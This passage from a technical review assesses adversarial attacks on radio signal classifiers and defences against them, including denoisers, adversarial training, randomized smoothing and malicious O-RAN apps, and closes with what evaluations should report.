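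The signs can only raise suspicion. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every check on their list. For instance, query attacks reveal many cases of gradient masking but tend to do badly against randomised models, so gradient attacks and query attacks could both fail on the same vulnerable classifier.

### A denoiser for modulation classification

In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, proposed a denoiser for the 24 modulations of RML2018.01A at an SNR of 10 dB. They mix each training signal x with random noise n,

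x_t = t x + (1 − t) n

and train a transformer to recover x from the mixture. In use, the receiver gives the network an incoming signal and a value of t, which tells the network how much noise to expect. A low value removes more of the perturbation but also more of the signal. Without an attack, accuracy is 80.4% at t = 0.9, 70.0% at 0.85 and only 37.7% at 0.7. Liu and colleagues chose 0.85 for their main comparison.

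These are the accuracies at that setting, for two limits on the change to any single entry:

| Attack | Limit 0.100 | Limit 0.200 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 42.3% | 37.1% |
| Basic iterative method (PGD without a random start) | 40.3% | 35.4% |
| Momentum iterative method (MIM) | 34.6% | 22.8% |
| AutoAttack | 46.7% | 37.8% |

AutoAttack combines four attacks: two versions of APGD, a search for the smallest perturbation, and a query attack called Square. Researchers use it because it normally finds more errors than PGD or MIM alone. Here it found the fewest errors at both limits, and at the 0.100 limit it left accuracy 12 percentage points higher than MIM did.

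The most likely explanation is that the attacks did not include the denoiser. The paper doesn't say this directly, but it defines an attack as a search for a perturbation that makes the classifier give a wrong label, and the only weights in the formula are the classifier's. It also describes the denoiser as a separate step that receives the finished signal.

The results also resemble those of a transfer test. Liu and colleagues attribute MIM's greater success to its highly transferable perturbations, but transferability matters mainly when the attacked model differs from the one used to compute the perturbation. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which search for perturbations that barely cross the decision boundary, left accuracy at 60% or more. Such perturbations also transferred poorly between protocol classifiers. One part of AutoAttack searches for them too, which may be why the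 whole ensemble did badly.

Another possible cause is the number of iterations. PGD, MIM and AutoAttack each ran for ten iterations, and the Carlini-Wagner attack ran for at most nine, far fewer than its designers used. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks on common image datasets generally need up to 100 or 1,000 iterations to converge, and query attacks sometimes need more than 100,000 queries. Running only ten iterations might therefore have severely weakened AutoAttack even if it included the denoiser.

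A smaller oddity is that, at t = 0.7, accuracy was 40.0% under the basic iterative method with a limit of 0.100, higher than the 37.7% without an attack. The difference is only 2.3 points, so it could come from the choice of test signals.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by running PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together at the 0.100 limit, first for ten iterations and then for several hundred. If accuracy after ten iterations is far below 42.3%, the original attacks almost certainly left out the denoiser. If accuracy is still near 42.3% after ten iterations and falls only with more, the original attacks stopped too early. If it never falls much, the defence has passed a much better test than the published one. The experiment should be easy to run, because the denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network and the published procedure uses it only once per signal.

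The answer also affects the paper's main comparison. Liu and colleagues report that their method's accuracy under PGD is at least 20.58% higher, in relative terms, than that of a classifier trained on perturbed signals. At a perturbation limit of 0.100, their method's accuracy is 42.3% and the other classifier's is at most about 35%. If they used that classifier's own weights to compute the attack on it, but ignored the denoiser when attacking their own system, the two defences did not face equally strong attacks.

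### A jamming detector that gradient attacks could not fool

*CITADEL* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, June 2026) does include the defence in its attacks, but the results still show a warning sign. The system detects jamming from the channel measurements that Wi-Fi devices already make. A tiny network on each sensor flags suspicious stretches of measurements, and a larger system then classifies them and checks whether they resemble the training data. The attacker wants jamming to pass as normal traffic, and may change each frequency's strength by up to 1 dB and its phase by up to 10 degrees.

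Without an attack, the system caught all jamming of the types it was trained on. For jamming that sweeps across frequencies, these are the shares that escaped at the largest budget:

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Share that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack on both stages | All weights | 0.0% |
| Gradient attack on two parts of the second stage | All weights | 0.57% |
| Square | 2,000 queries that return a score | 4.1% |
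| Magmaw, a trained perturbation generator | Surrogate models | 57.9% |

An attacker who has the weights could also run Square or Magmaw. The white-box escape rate for this kind of jamming is therefore at least 57.9%, although it appears to be below 1% when only gradient attacks are used.

Bouferroum and colleagues attribute Square's advantage to conflicting gradients. They argue that a gradient attack has to fool both stages at once, but the directions that fool the two stages are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.007. A query attack uses only one overall score and can apply its whole budget wherever it helps.

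This explanation has two problems. First, perpendicular directions do not conflict. A step halfway between them makes about 71% as much progress on each as a step of the same size in that direction would. The directions would work against each other only if the cosine between them were clearly negative.

The attacker also needs to fool only the first stage, because the second stage never sees what the first lets through. Bouferroum and colleagues tested a gradient attack on the first stage alone, where no conflict is possible, and on average less than 0.7% of jamming escaped across three types. Even if every escape was sweeping jamming, less than 2.1% of that type escaped, about half the 4.1% that escaped under Square. The gradient attack must therefore have missed perturbations that fool the first stage.

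The paper rules out masked gradients because every loss in the attack is differentiable, and because 1, 10 and 100 steps gave the same escape rates. Neither argument is convincing, because a differentiable model can still have misleading gradients, and extra steps make no difference if the attack is stuck. In one test, 200 steps moved the first stage's score only from 0.942 to 0.941. A useful check would be to start the gradient attack from perturbations that Magmaw found and see whether it can improve on them.

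Bouferroum and colleagues do not count jamming that evades the first stage as a security breach. They regard the second stage as the real barrier and argue that jamming the first stage misses is either too weak to harm the link or will be caught once it becomes harmful. Supporting this argument would require measuring how well the link works while the perturbed jamming is present.

### Adversarial training

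Adversarial training teaches the classifier to label perturbed signals correctly. It looks for the weights θ that minimise the average, over the training signals, of

max L( f(x + r; θ), y ), over all perturbations r within the budget

Engineers compute a PGD perturbation for each training signal and update the weights using the perturbed signal. They have to recompute the perturbations as the weights change, which makes training slow. Liu and colleagues needed 14.7 GPU-hours for this training, compared with 1.2 for their denoiser.

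Its great advantage for testing is that the defence consists entirely of the weights. Any white-box attack on the trained classifier automatically includes it.

Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021), in *SafeAMC*, applied adversarial training to two modulation classifiers on RML2018.01A. One was the network that Flowers and colleagues had used, and the other was a deeper ResNet. They trained with 7 steps of PGD and tested with 20. The accuracies are averages over all SNRs from −20 to 30 dB, so they are low even without an attack:

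| Network | PSR in training | No attack | PSR −25 dB | PSR −20 dB | PSR −15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers's network | No perturbation | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| Flowers's network | −20 dB | 37.2% | 29.2% | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| Flowers's network | −15 dB | 32.4% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 21.4% |
| ResNet | No perturbation | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| ResNet | −20 dB | 36.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 28.6% |
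| ResNet | −15 dB | 31.2% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 28.1% |

Training the ResNet on perturbations at a PSR of −20 dB raised its accuracy under attacks of the same strength by 14.8 points but lowered its accuracy on ordinary signals by 24.7 points. By the earlier formula, this training raises expected accuracy only if attackers perturb more than about 63% of signals. Flowers's network gained 20.0 points and lost 8.0, so its threshold is about 29%. Training on stronger perturbations made Flowers's network more robust but not the ResNet. Maroto and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

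Part of the loss may be unavoidable. In a separate test on RML2016.10a, the trained network could no longer distinguish QAM16 from QAM64, and Maroto and colleagues believe that a perturbation at −20 dB is strong enough to turn one modulation into the other. This is plausible because, by a rough calculation, a perturbation at about −20 dB can move every QAM16 symbol halfway to the nearest QAM64 state if both modulations have the same average power. Much beyond that point, no classifier could reliably recover the original modulation, so it would be unfair to count its answer as an error.

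Training and testing with similar attacks can also make a classifier look more robust than it is, because it may learn to resist that attack in particular. Twenty steps of PGD are a stronger test than seven, but the method of attack is the same. Testing with a query attack and a transferred attack as well would make the figures more convincing.

### Defences from 2025

Later defences often add something to adversarial training, which raises the question of whether the attacker knew about the addition.

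*Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* tests its defence with an attack on both the classifier and the detector. The defence trains a transformer on ordinary and perturbed signals, with a second output that indicates whether a signal looks perturbed. It succeeds if the network either classifies the signal correctly or flags it. The attack therefore combines the classifier's loss with the detector's, and PGD stops only when the label is wrong and the signal is not flagged. At an SNR of 10 dB and a PNR of 0 dB, the defence failed on 32% of attacked signals, while an adversarially trained transformer without the detector failed on almost all of them.

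This is a proper adaptive attack, but probably not the strongest. It gives the two losses equal weight, and a different weighting might work better. It also uses the full budget every time, although a weaker perturbation may be harder to detect. Under the one-step attack, the detection rate rose from 85% at a PNR of −10 dB to 89% at 0 dB. An attacker who is allowed 0 dB can still choose −10 dB, so researchers should count a signal as safe only if the defence also withstands the weaker perturbations.

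The printed PGD algorithm has the same error as the one in the fingerprinting paper by Ma and colleagues. This error, too, is probably only in the text, because PGD and the one-step attack gave clearly different results.

The attacker's knowledge is less clear in *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The defence detects an attack, estimates how much each I/Q value contributes to the correct answer, removes positions whose contribution is negative, and retrains the classifier on the perturbed signals that result. Dong and colleagues define FGSM, PGD and the other attacks using only the classification network. An attacker who knew the defence would also try to avoid detection and to concentrate the perturbation in positions that the receiver keeps. The definitions include neither aim, so good results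 against these attacks would not show that the defence withstands an attack designed with the defence in mind.

The distillation defence from the earlier comparison is easier to judge. It trains a compact transformer to imitate a large, robust one and adds no separate detector or filter, so an attack that uses the compact model's weights accounts for the whole defence.

### Randomized smoothing

A certificate is a proof of robustness, so it doesn't depend on a search for attacks. Randomized smoothing, as developed by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), can provide one for almost any classifier. The receiver makes many copies of the incoming signal, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of each copy, classifies the copies and takes the most common label.

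Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. No perturbation with a Euclidean norm below

R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius R is 1.28σ.

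The formula comes from the worst arrangement of the classes. A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and it does the most harm when the class boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift. If 90% of the copies are on the original class's side of such a boundary, the centre of the cloud is 1.28σ from it, and a shift of that size leaves only half the copies with their original label. Any other arrangement with the same probabilities requires at least as large a shift to reach that point.

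The receiver has to estimate p_A from a limited number of copies. If it chooses the label using one batch and all 20 copies in a second batch get that label, p_A is at least 0.86 with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.08σ. If the second batch has 100,000 copies and they all get that label, the radius rises to about 4.0σ.

These radii are small compared with the noise that the receiver adds. A recording in RML2016.10a has 256 entries, so the norm of the added noise is about √256 = 16 times σ. If the added noise is as strong as the noise already in the signal, 20 unanimous copies certify perturbations up to a PNR of about −23 dB, and 100,000 unanimous copies up to about −12 dB. Sadeghi and Larsson's attack made the classifier mislabel every signal at a PNR of about 0 dB. A larger σ would extend the certificate, but the noise added in this example already doubles the total noise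 power, which lowers the SNR by 3 dB.

Certified accuracy is the share of test signals that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a radius at least as large as the budget. Like any certificate, it gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, though with a small statistical risk of error. Gradient masking cannot inflate it, because the proof doesn't use gradients.

Kim and colleagues, who designed the channel-aware attacks on VT-CNN2, also tried randomized smoothing on that network. They first added noisy copies of the training samples to the training data. Noise with a σ of 0.001 or 0.005 improved accuracy at every perturbation strength they tested. A σ of 0.01 improved accuracy against strong perturbations but reduced it against weak ones. These results come from particular attacks, so they don't certify that the classifier is robust.

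For the certified part, Kim and colleagues used 20 noisy copies of each signal, with a σ of 0.001, and described two signals, both QAM64. The attack had made the classifier label the first signal 8PSK, but the classifier labelled all 20 copies QAM64, a result they called certified with 95% confidence. The second signal had been mislabelled as QAM16. The classifier labelled 14 of its copies QAM64 and six QAM16. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven 11.5% of the time, so the classifier declined to answer.

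The paper's test checks only whether the most common label among 20 copies is the most probable one. Showing how far an attacker could move the signal before that label changed would require the radius, but the paper reports neither a radius nor a certified accuracy. When all 20 copies get the same label, the formula gives a radius of about 0.001 on the paper's scale.

A receiver can compute such a radius for every signal it receives, without knowing the correct label. If the perturbation is smaller than the radius, the smoothed classifier would have given the same answer without it, although that answer may still be wrong. But computing a radius of 4σ requires 100,000 classifications of a recording that lasts about 128 microseconds.

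## What can a white-box result say about a deployed classifier?

A white-box test measures one trained model on one set of signals. A deployed classifier may have different weights and receive different signals, and an attacker may be unable to reach its input. The classifier is also part of a larger system, so the harm from a wrong label depends on what that system does with the label.

### The model in service

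Radio attack papers usually target models that the researchers trained themselves, rather than a regulator's monitoring system, a commercial sensor for shared bands or a commercial drone detector. Usama and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they knew of no standard machine-learning modulation classifier for self-managing networks, so they trained nine classifiers using common methods. Gazit and colleagues fine-tuned five pretrained object detectors on recordings of four drones. A commercial drone detector might start from the same networks, but it might also decode the drone's transmissions or combine radio with radar and cameras.

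DeepSig advises against using the RadioML datasets with OmniSIG, its signal-recognition product. A result for VT-CNN2 on RML2016.10a is therefore weak evidence about OmniSIG.

Knowing a fielded model's architecture isn't enough to reproduce a white-box attack on it. Gazit and colleagues used white-box perturbations to reduce the detectors' average precision for the Mavic 2 Zoom to almost zero. When they computed the perturbation on a copy with the same architecture but different training recordings, average precision stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. A laboratory that attacks its own copy of a fielded detector therefore measures how fragile the copy is, which is only indirect evidence of how fragile the original is. It could train several copies on different recordings and run a white-box attack on each. If all of them fail at about the same perturbation budget, the original probably would too.

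### The signals in service

DeepSig once offered the RadioML sets as "standard datasets" for research and comparison. It now provides them for "historical and educational usage" and recommends that researchers create their own datasets from real data.

The public code that generated RML2016.10a contains several mistakes, and some of them affect attack results:

- The code uses 10^(−SNR/10) as the standard deviation of the noise, but that is the formula for its power. The real SNR in decibels is therefore about twice the label, and the labels from −20 to 18 dB stand for roughly −40 to 36 dB.
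- The clock drift has a limit of 500 Hz but builds up so slowly that it almost always stays within 6 Hz. At the dataset's sampling rate of 200 kHz, that is 0.003% of the sampling rate.
- The speech for the WBFM and AM-DSB signals comes from the first quarter of a second of the podcast, before anyone speaks. Those signals are almost bare carriers throughout, which helps explain why classifiers confuse them.

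The first mistake changes the meaning of a PNR but does not affect the PSR. Suppose researchers attack signals labelled 10 dB and use the label to set a PNR of 0 dB, which gives a PSR of −10 dB. The real SNR is about 20 dB, so the real PNR is −10 + 20 = 10 dB, and the perturbation is ten times as strong as the noise. If Sadeghi and Larsson relied on the labels, noise hid their perturbations at this SNR much less than they believed.

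The second mistake removes frequency offsets that would hinder an attacker. Flowers and colleagues noticed that RML2016.10a had few of these offsets and made their own data to study them. An offset of 0.1% of the sampling rate, over thirty times the drift in RML2016.10a, was enough to weaken their attack.

Boegner and colleagues also found that the dataset applies the same simulated channel effects to every modulation, so a network could learn to compensate for that one channel instead of learning what distinguishes the signals. They trained a small and a larger version of the same image network on the 2018 dataset, and the small one overfitted immediately. When they added artificial variations to the training signals, both versions reached similar accuracy, although larger networks normally do better on hard problems. Comparisons of large and small networks on these data may therefore not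 hold for more varied signals.

Their replacement dataset shifts signals by up to 16% of the sampling rate and varies the echoes, but it is also simulated. Real recordings are harder to control. Gazit and colleagues trained their detectors on recordings from a shielded room and then tested them in an office. Without an attack, one detector (Faster R-CNN) missed 14.7% of the signals from the drones that the attacker did not want to hide, at a distance of 3 metres. During the attack it missed only 6.9%, and its miss rate also fell at 5 and 7 metres. Repeated recordings would have shown whether the attack helped this detector find the other drones or conditions changed between two consecutive recordings.

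An operator who collects real data also has to keep collecting it. Huang and colleagues point out that large models need more labelled data than operators can easily obtain where conditions change quickly.

Differences between laboratory and real signals could make a laboratory result too pessimistic or too optimistic. A classifier trained on varied signals may rely less on details that a perturbation can easily change. But real signals may be harder to classify even without an attack, which would put more of them close to a decision boundary.

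### How an attacker could obtain the weights

A portable receiver that runs its own classifier contains the weights, so anyone who captures the receiver may be able to extract them. Keeping the classifier on a central server avoids this, but then the receiver has to send its samples to the server. An operator who adapts a publicly available neural network gives attackers a good starting point for a surrogate, though not the final weights.

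An attacker could also obtain a classifier through an employee or contractor, or by breaking into a company's systems. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja et al., 2025) mentions a malware attack on SK Telecom that leaked 26.96 million user records, and a breach at NTT Com that exposed information on nearly 18,000 organisations. These incidents show that attackers can get into telecom companies' systems, but they involved customer data and don't show that anyone has stolen a signal classifier.

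An attacker with access to a model's outputs may not need to steal the model. The black-box attacker in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) instead uses the outputs to build a surrogate.

An attacker who has the weights still needs a way to deliver the perturbation. Direct access to a monitoring receiver requires a break-in, and an attacker who has broken in may find it easier to delete the report or switch off the receiver than to compute a perturbation.

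### A malicious app inside a cellular network

Direct access is more plausible in cellular networks that follow O-RAN, a set of open standards for combining equipment and software from different vendors. Controllers in these networks run third-party apps, called xApps if they make decisions within 10 milliseconds to 1 second and rApps if they make slower ones. The xApps read measurements of the radio network from a shared database. A malicious app that can write to this database can alter a measurement before another app reads it, so the perturbation never passes through a radio channel.

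Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, built an attack of this kind against an xApp that identifies the type of interference at a base station. The xApp classifies scalograms, which are images of how a signal's frequencies change over time. On simulated 5G signals with three classes, it was 99.9% accurate without an attack. A white-box PGD attack reduced its accuracy to zero when it could change each pixel by 4%. FGSM did less damage and, at high power, only reduced the classifier to random guessing.

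In this experiment, a MATLAB simulation replaced the base station, and a small web server replaced the shared database. The result shows what a malicious app could do with write access, but not that a real controller would grant it.

In this set-up, the classifier stores its predictions in the same database as the measurements, and the base station reads the predictions from there. An app that can change anything in the database may also be able to attack more easily by overwriting the prediction, which requires no gradient. Perturbing the measurements is useful only if the controller protects predictions better than measurements, or if the operator would be more likely to notice an altered prediction than an altered measurement.

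Gajjar and colleagues examined how an app might get write access. The O-RAN specifications require certificates for apps, checks that nobody has tampered with their software, and limits on the data they can use. An app can meet these requirements and still contain hidden malicious code, and most controllers do not monitor what apps do after installation. An operator might also give an app permission to write data that it only needs to read.

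*Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (2024) assumes that a malicious xApp can read and write shared data. It cites an O-RAN working group's finding that the databases lacked authentication or authorisation. The specifications that Gajjar and colleagues describe do require authentication, so the standard has probably become stricter, though products may not all comply. According to *ZT-RIC* (2024), the working group also identified leaks from the database to malicious xApps as a major risk. An app that can only read may still be able to copy a model, but it needs another way to deliver a perturbation.

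The attack by Gajjar and colleagues doesn't require the target's weights. The malicious app observes the target's inputs and decisions and trains a surrogate on them. The app then computes a universal perturbation, because tailoring one to each input could take too long for an xApp. They tested the attack against an interference classifier on an LTE and 5G testbed, and against a power-saving rApp on an emulator. They report that the attack was as effective as the best white-box attacks in every scenario they considered.

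A malicious app in an O-RAN system sees the target's actual inputs and outputs, while an attacker with only an antenna usually sees neither. Keeping the weights secret would therefore protect an O-RAN app much less than it would protect a passive monitoring receiver. A white-box test with direct access may be close to a realistic attack on an O-RAN app, if the malicious app can write to the database.

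Other work varies the input or the attacker. *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (2024) used a malicious xApp to attack both stored spectrograms and network performance measurements. In *Rogue Cell* (2025), an untrusted cell targets the app that steers traffic through the network. Because the attacker is a cell and not an app, better vetting of apps would not stop it.

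### What the system does with a wrong label

In the experiment by Sapavath and colleagues, the base station responds to each label differently. If the label is chirp interference, which sweeps across frequencies, it switches to a modulation that carries fewer bits per symbol. If the label is continuous-wave interference, which stays on one frequency, it moves to another channel. If the label is no interference, it does nothing. Some errors therefore cost more than others:

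| Actual signal | Wrong label | Response | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | Chirp | Fewer bits per symbol | The link loses capacity for no reason |
| No interference | Continuous wave | Change of channel | The base station switches unnecessarily |
| Chirp | No interference | None | The interference continues to cause errors |
| Continuous wave | Chirp | Fewer bits per symbol | The link loses capacity and stays on the affected channel |

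A switch from QAM256 to QAM32, for example, cuts bits per symbol from eight to five, a loss of 37.5%. Sapavath and colleagues found that the attacked classifier often chose the chirp label, and that average capacity fell in their simulation. An attacker who wanted to reduce capacity would target that label. Gajjar and colleagues include targeted universal perturbations for this purpose. Accuracy alone cannot show how much capacity an error removes, because it counts all four errors in the table equally.

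Errors have different consequences in other uses. Huang and colleagues say that operators can use modulation recognition to find sources of interference, correct mistaken reports that a band is occupied, and locate network faults. A false alert wastes time if an engineer checks each one, but an error immediately affects users if the system changes channels automatically.

The system may also combine several classifications, as Boegner and colleagues suggest for longer signals. At a million samples per second, an eighth of a second contains about 1,000 windows of 128 samples. If the classifier labels 55% of the windows correctly under attack, a majority vote would be right more than 99.9% of the time if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't. A universal perturbation might fool the classifier on every window of one transmission and on none of another, and then voting wouldn't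 help. Researchers have to attack the whole system to learn how much voting helps.

### What five test results establish

Suppose that researchers test one smoothed classifier with one perturbation budget and get these invented results:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 82% |
| Random noise with the same power as the perturbation | 80% |
| Surrogate attack | 55% |
| Strongest white-box attack | 18% |
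| Certified accuracy | 10% |

Of 100 test signals, the classifier labels 18 incorrectly without an attack. The white-box attack causes errors on another 64, leaving 18 correct. The certificate guarantees 10 of those. The remaining 8 are undecided: the attack failed on them, but a better one might succeed. The accuracy left by the best possible white-box attack therefore satisfies

10% ≤ A*(white) ≤ 18%

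An attacker without the weights can already reduce accuracy to 55% by using the surrogate, so the best attack available to them leaves at most 55%. The certificate applies to every attacker within the budget, whatever they know. This gives

10% ≤ A*(black) ≤ 55%

The surrogate result is an upper limit on this accuracy, so an attacker with a better surrogate might still reduce accuracy to 30%. Even 18% is not a safe lower limit, because of the 8 undecided signals.

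Random noise lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points and the white-box attack lowers it by 64, so nearly all the damage comes from the shape of the perturbation rather than its power.

These lower limits do not apply to an attacker with more power. Raising the power by 6 dB doubles the perturbation's norm, so a signal is still guaranteed only if its certified radius is at least twice the original budget. If all 10 guaranteed signals have radii between 1 and 1.9 times the budget, certified accuracy falls to zero. The upper limits still apply, because a stronger attacker can also send the weaker perturbation. Accuracy could then be anywhere from 0% to 18% under the best white-box attack, and from 0% to 55% under the best black-box attack.

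| Result | Permitted conclusion | Unsupported conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 82% without an attack | The classifier labels 82% of these test signals correctly | It will be 82% accurate in a new place or with a new receiver |
| 80% with noise | Random noise of this power does little damage | The classifier tolerates all interference of this power |
| 55% under the surrogate attack | An attacker without the weights can reduce accuracy at least this far | No attacker without the weights can reduce it further |
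| 18% under the white-box attack | Worst-case accuracy within the budget is at most 18% | Real attackers will reduce accuracy to 18% |
| 10% certified | Worst-case accuracy within the budget is at least 10%, with the stated statistical confidence | At least 10% of signals are safe from a stronger attacker |

The conclusions a white-box result permits apply only to the model and test signals evaluated. If the operator retrains the model, the guarantees no longer apply and have to be computed again.

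### Three published conclusions

Flowers and colleagues tested radio frequency machine learning (RFML) networks of one basic design on synthetic signals, with one attack and one task. They conclude that "similar vulnerabilities exist in all RFML systems" when the attacker has white-box knowledge. Their results prove that those networks were vulnerable at the perturbation powers tested, but not that all other RFML systems are vulnerable.

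Their statement also needs to specify a budget for the attacker's power, since almost any useful classifier fails if that power is unlimited. With a small enough budget, a certificate can rule out errors on some signals. The statement has held up well as a prediction about undefended neural networks, since later white-box attacks also succeeded against networks that identify devices, drones and interference. It is reasonable to assume that a new, undefended network is vulnerable until tests show otherwise, but how vulnerable it is still has to be measured.

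Sadeghi and Larsson's results support the claim that the perturbation does more damage than noise of the same received power. They also conclude that an attacker needs significantly less transmit power than a conventional jammer, but their results don't establish this, because they measured the perturbation's power at the classifier's input and transmit power also depends on the channel. They only conjecture that other deep-learning algorithms for radio "may suffer from the same security problem".

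Usama and colleagues say that current modulation classifiers "do not provide any deterrence" against adversarial examples. In their experiment, perturbations reduced the accuracy of nine classifiers. But a classifier that forces the attacker to use ten times as much power does provide some deterrence, and the paper doesn't give the perturbation sizes needed to rule out that these classifiers do so.

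### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation for a deployment decision should test the exact model that will go into service, including its defences and any processing before the classifier. The operator should repeat the evaluation after retraining. The test signals should come from the receivers and locations where the classifier will work. *The RFML Ecosystem* (2020) recommends that anyone making a radio dataset begin by identifying the expected degradations, such as channel types, transmitter imperfections and SNR. If the evaluation lists these degradations, the operator can tell when conditions no longer match the test.

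The report should also define SNR, because some researchers measure signal energy per symbol and others per bit. A QAM64 symbol carries six bits, so the per-symbol value is 7.8 dB higher than the per-bit value for the same signal.

All five kinds of result in the invented example are useful if the researchers obtain them on the same signals and at several perturbation powers. They should also state how many signals they tested. If 10 out of 100 signals have a certificate, the 95% confidence interval for certified accuracy runs from about 5% to 18%. With 1,000 out of 10,000, it runs from 9.4% to 10.6%.

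For each attack, the evaluation should explain how an attacker could obtain the necessary knowledge and deliver the perturbation. For an O-RAN app, this means listing who can read and write its inputs. For a receiver with an antenna, it means converting the perturbation budget into transmit power and distance. In free space, received power falls with the square of distance, so the signal from an attacker ten times as far away as the legitimate transmitter loses an extra 20 dB. If their antennas are alike, that attacker must match the legitimate transmitter's power to reach a PSR of −20 dB at the receiver.

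The results should include effects on the whole system, such as lost capacity, missed drones or unnecessary channel changes, so that the operator can compare them with a requirement set in advance. Suppose the operator of the invented classifier needs at least 70% accuracy under attack. The surrogate result of 55% is enough to reject the classifier if an attacker could realistically train that surrogate and deliver the perturbation. If the operator needs only 50%, an attacker with the weights can still push accuracy well below the requirement. If the weights stay secret, the tests don't settle whether the classifier meets the 50% requirement, because the surrogate attack left accuracy at 55% but the only guarantee is 10%.
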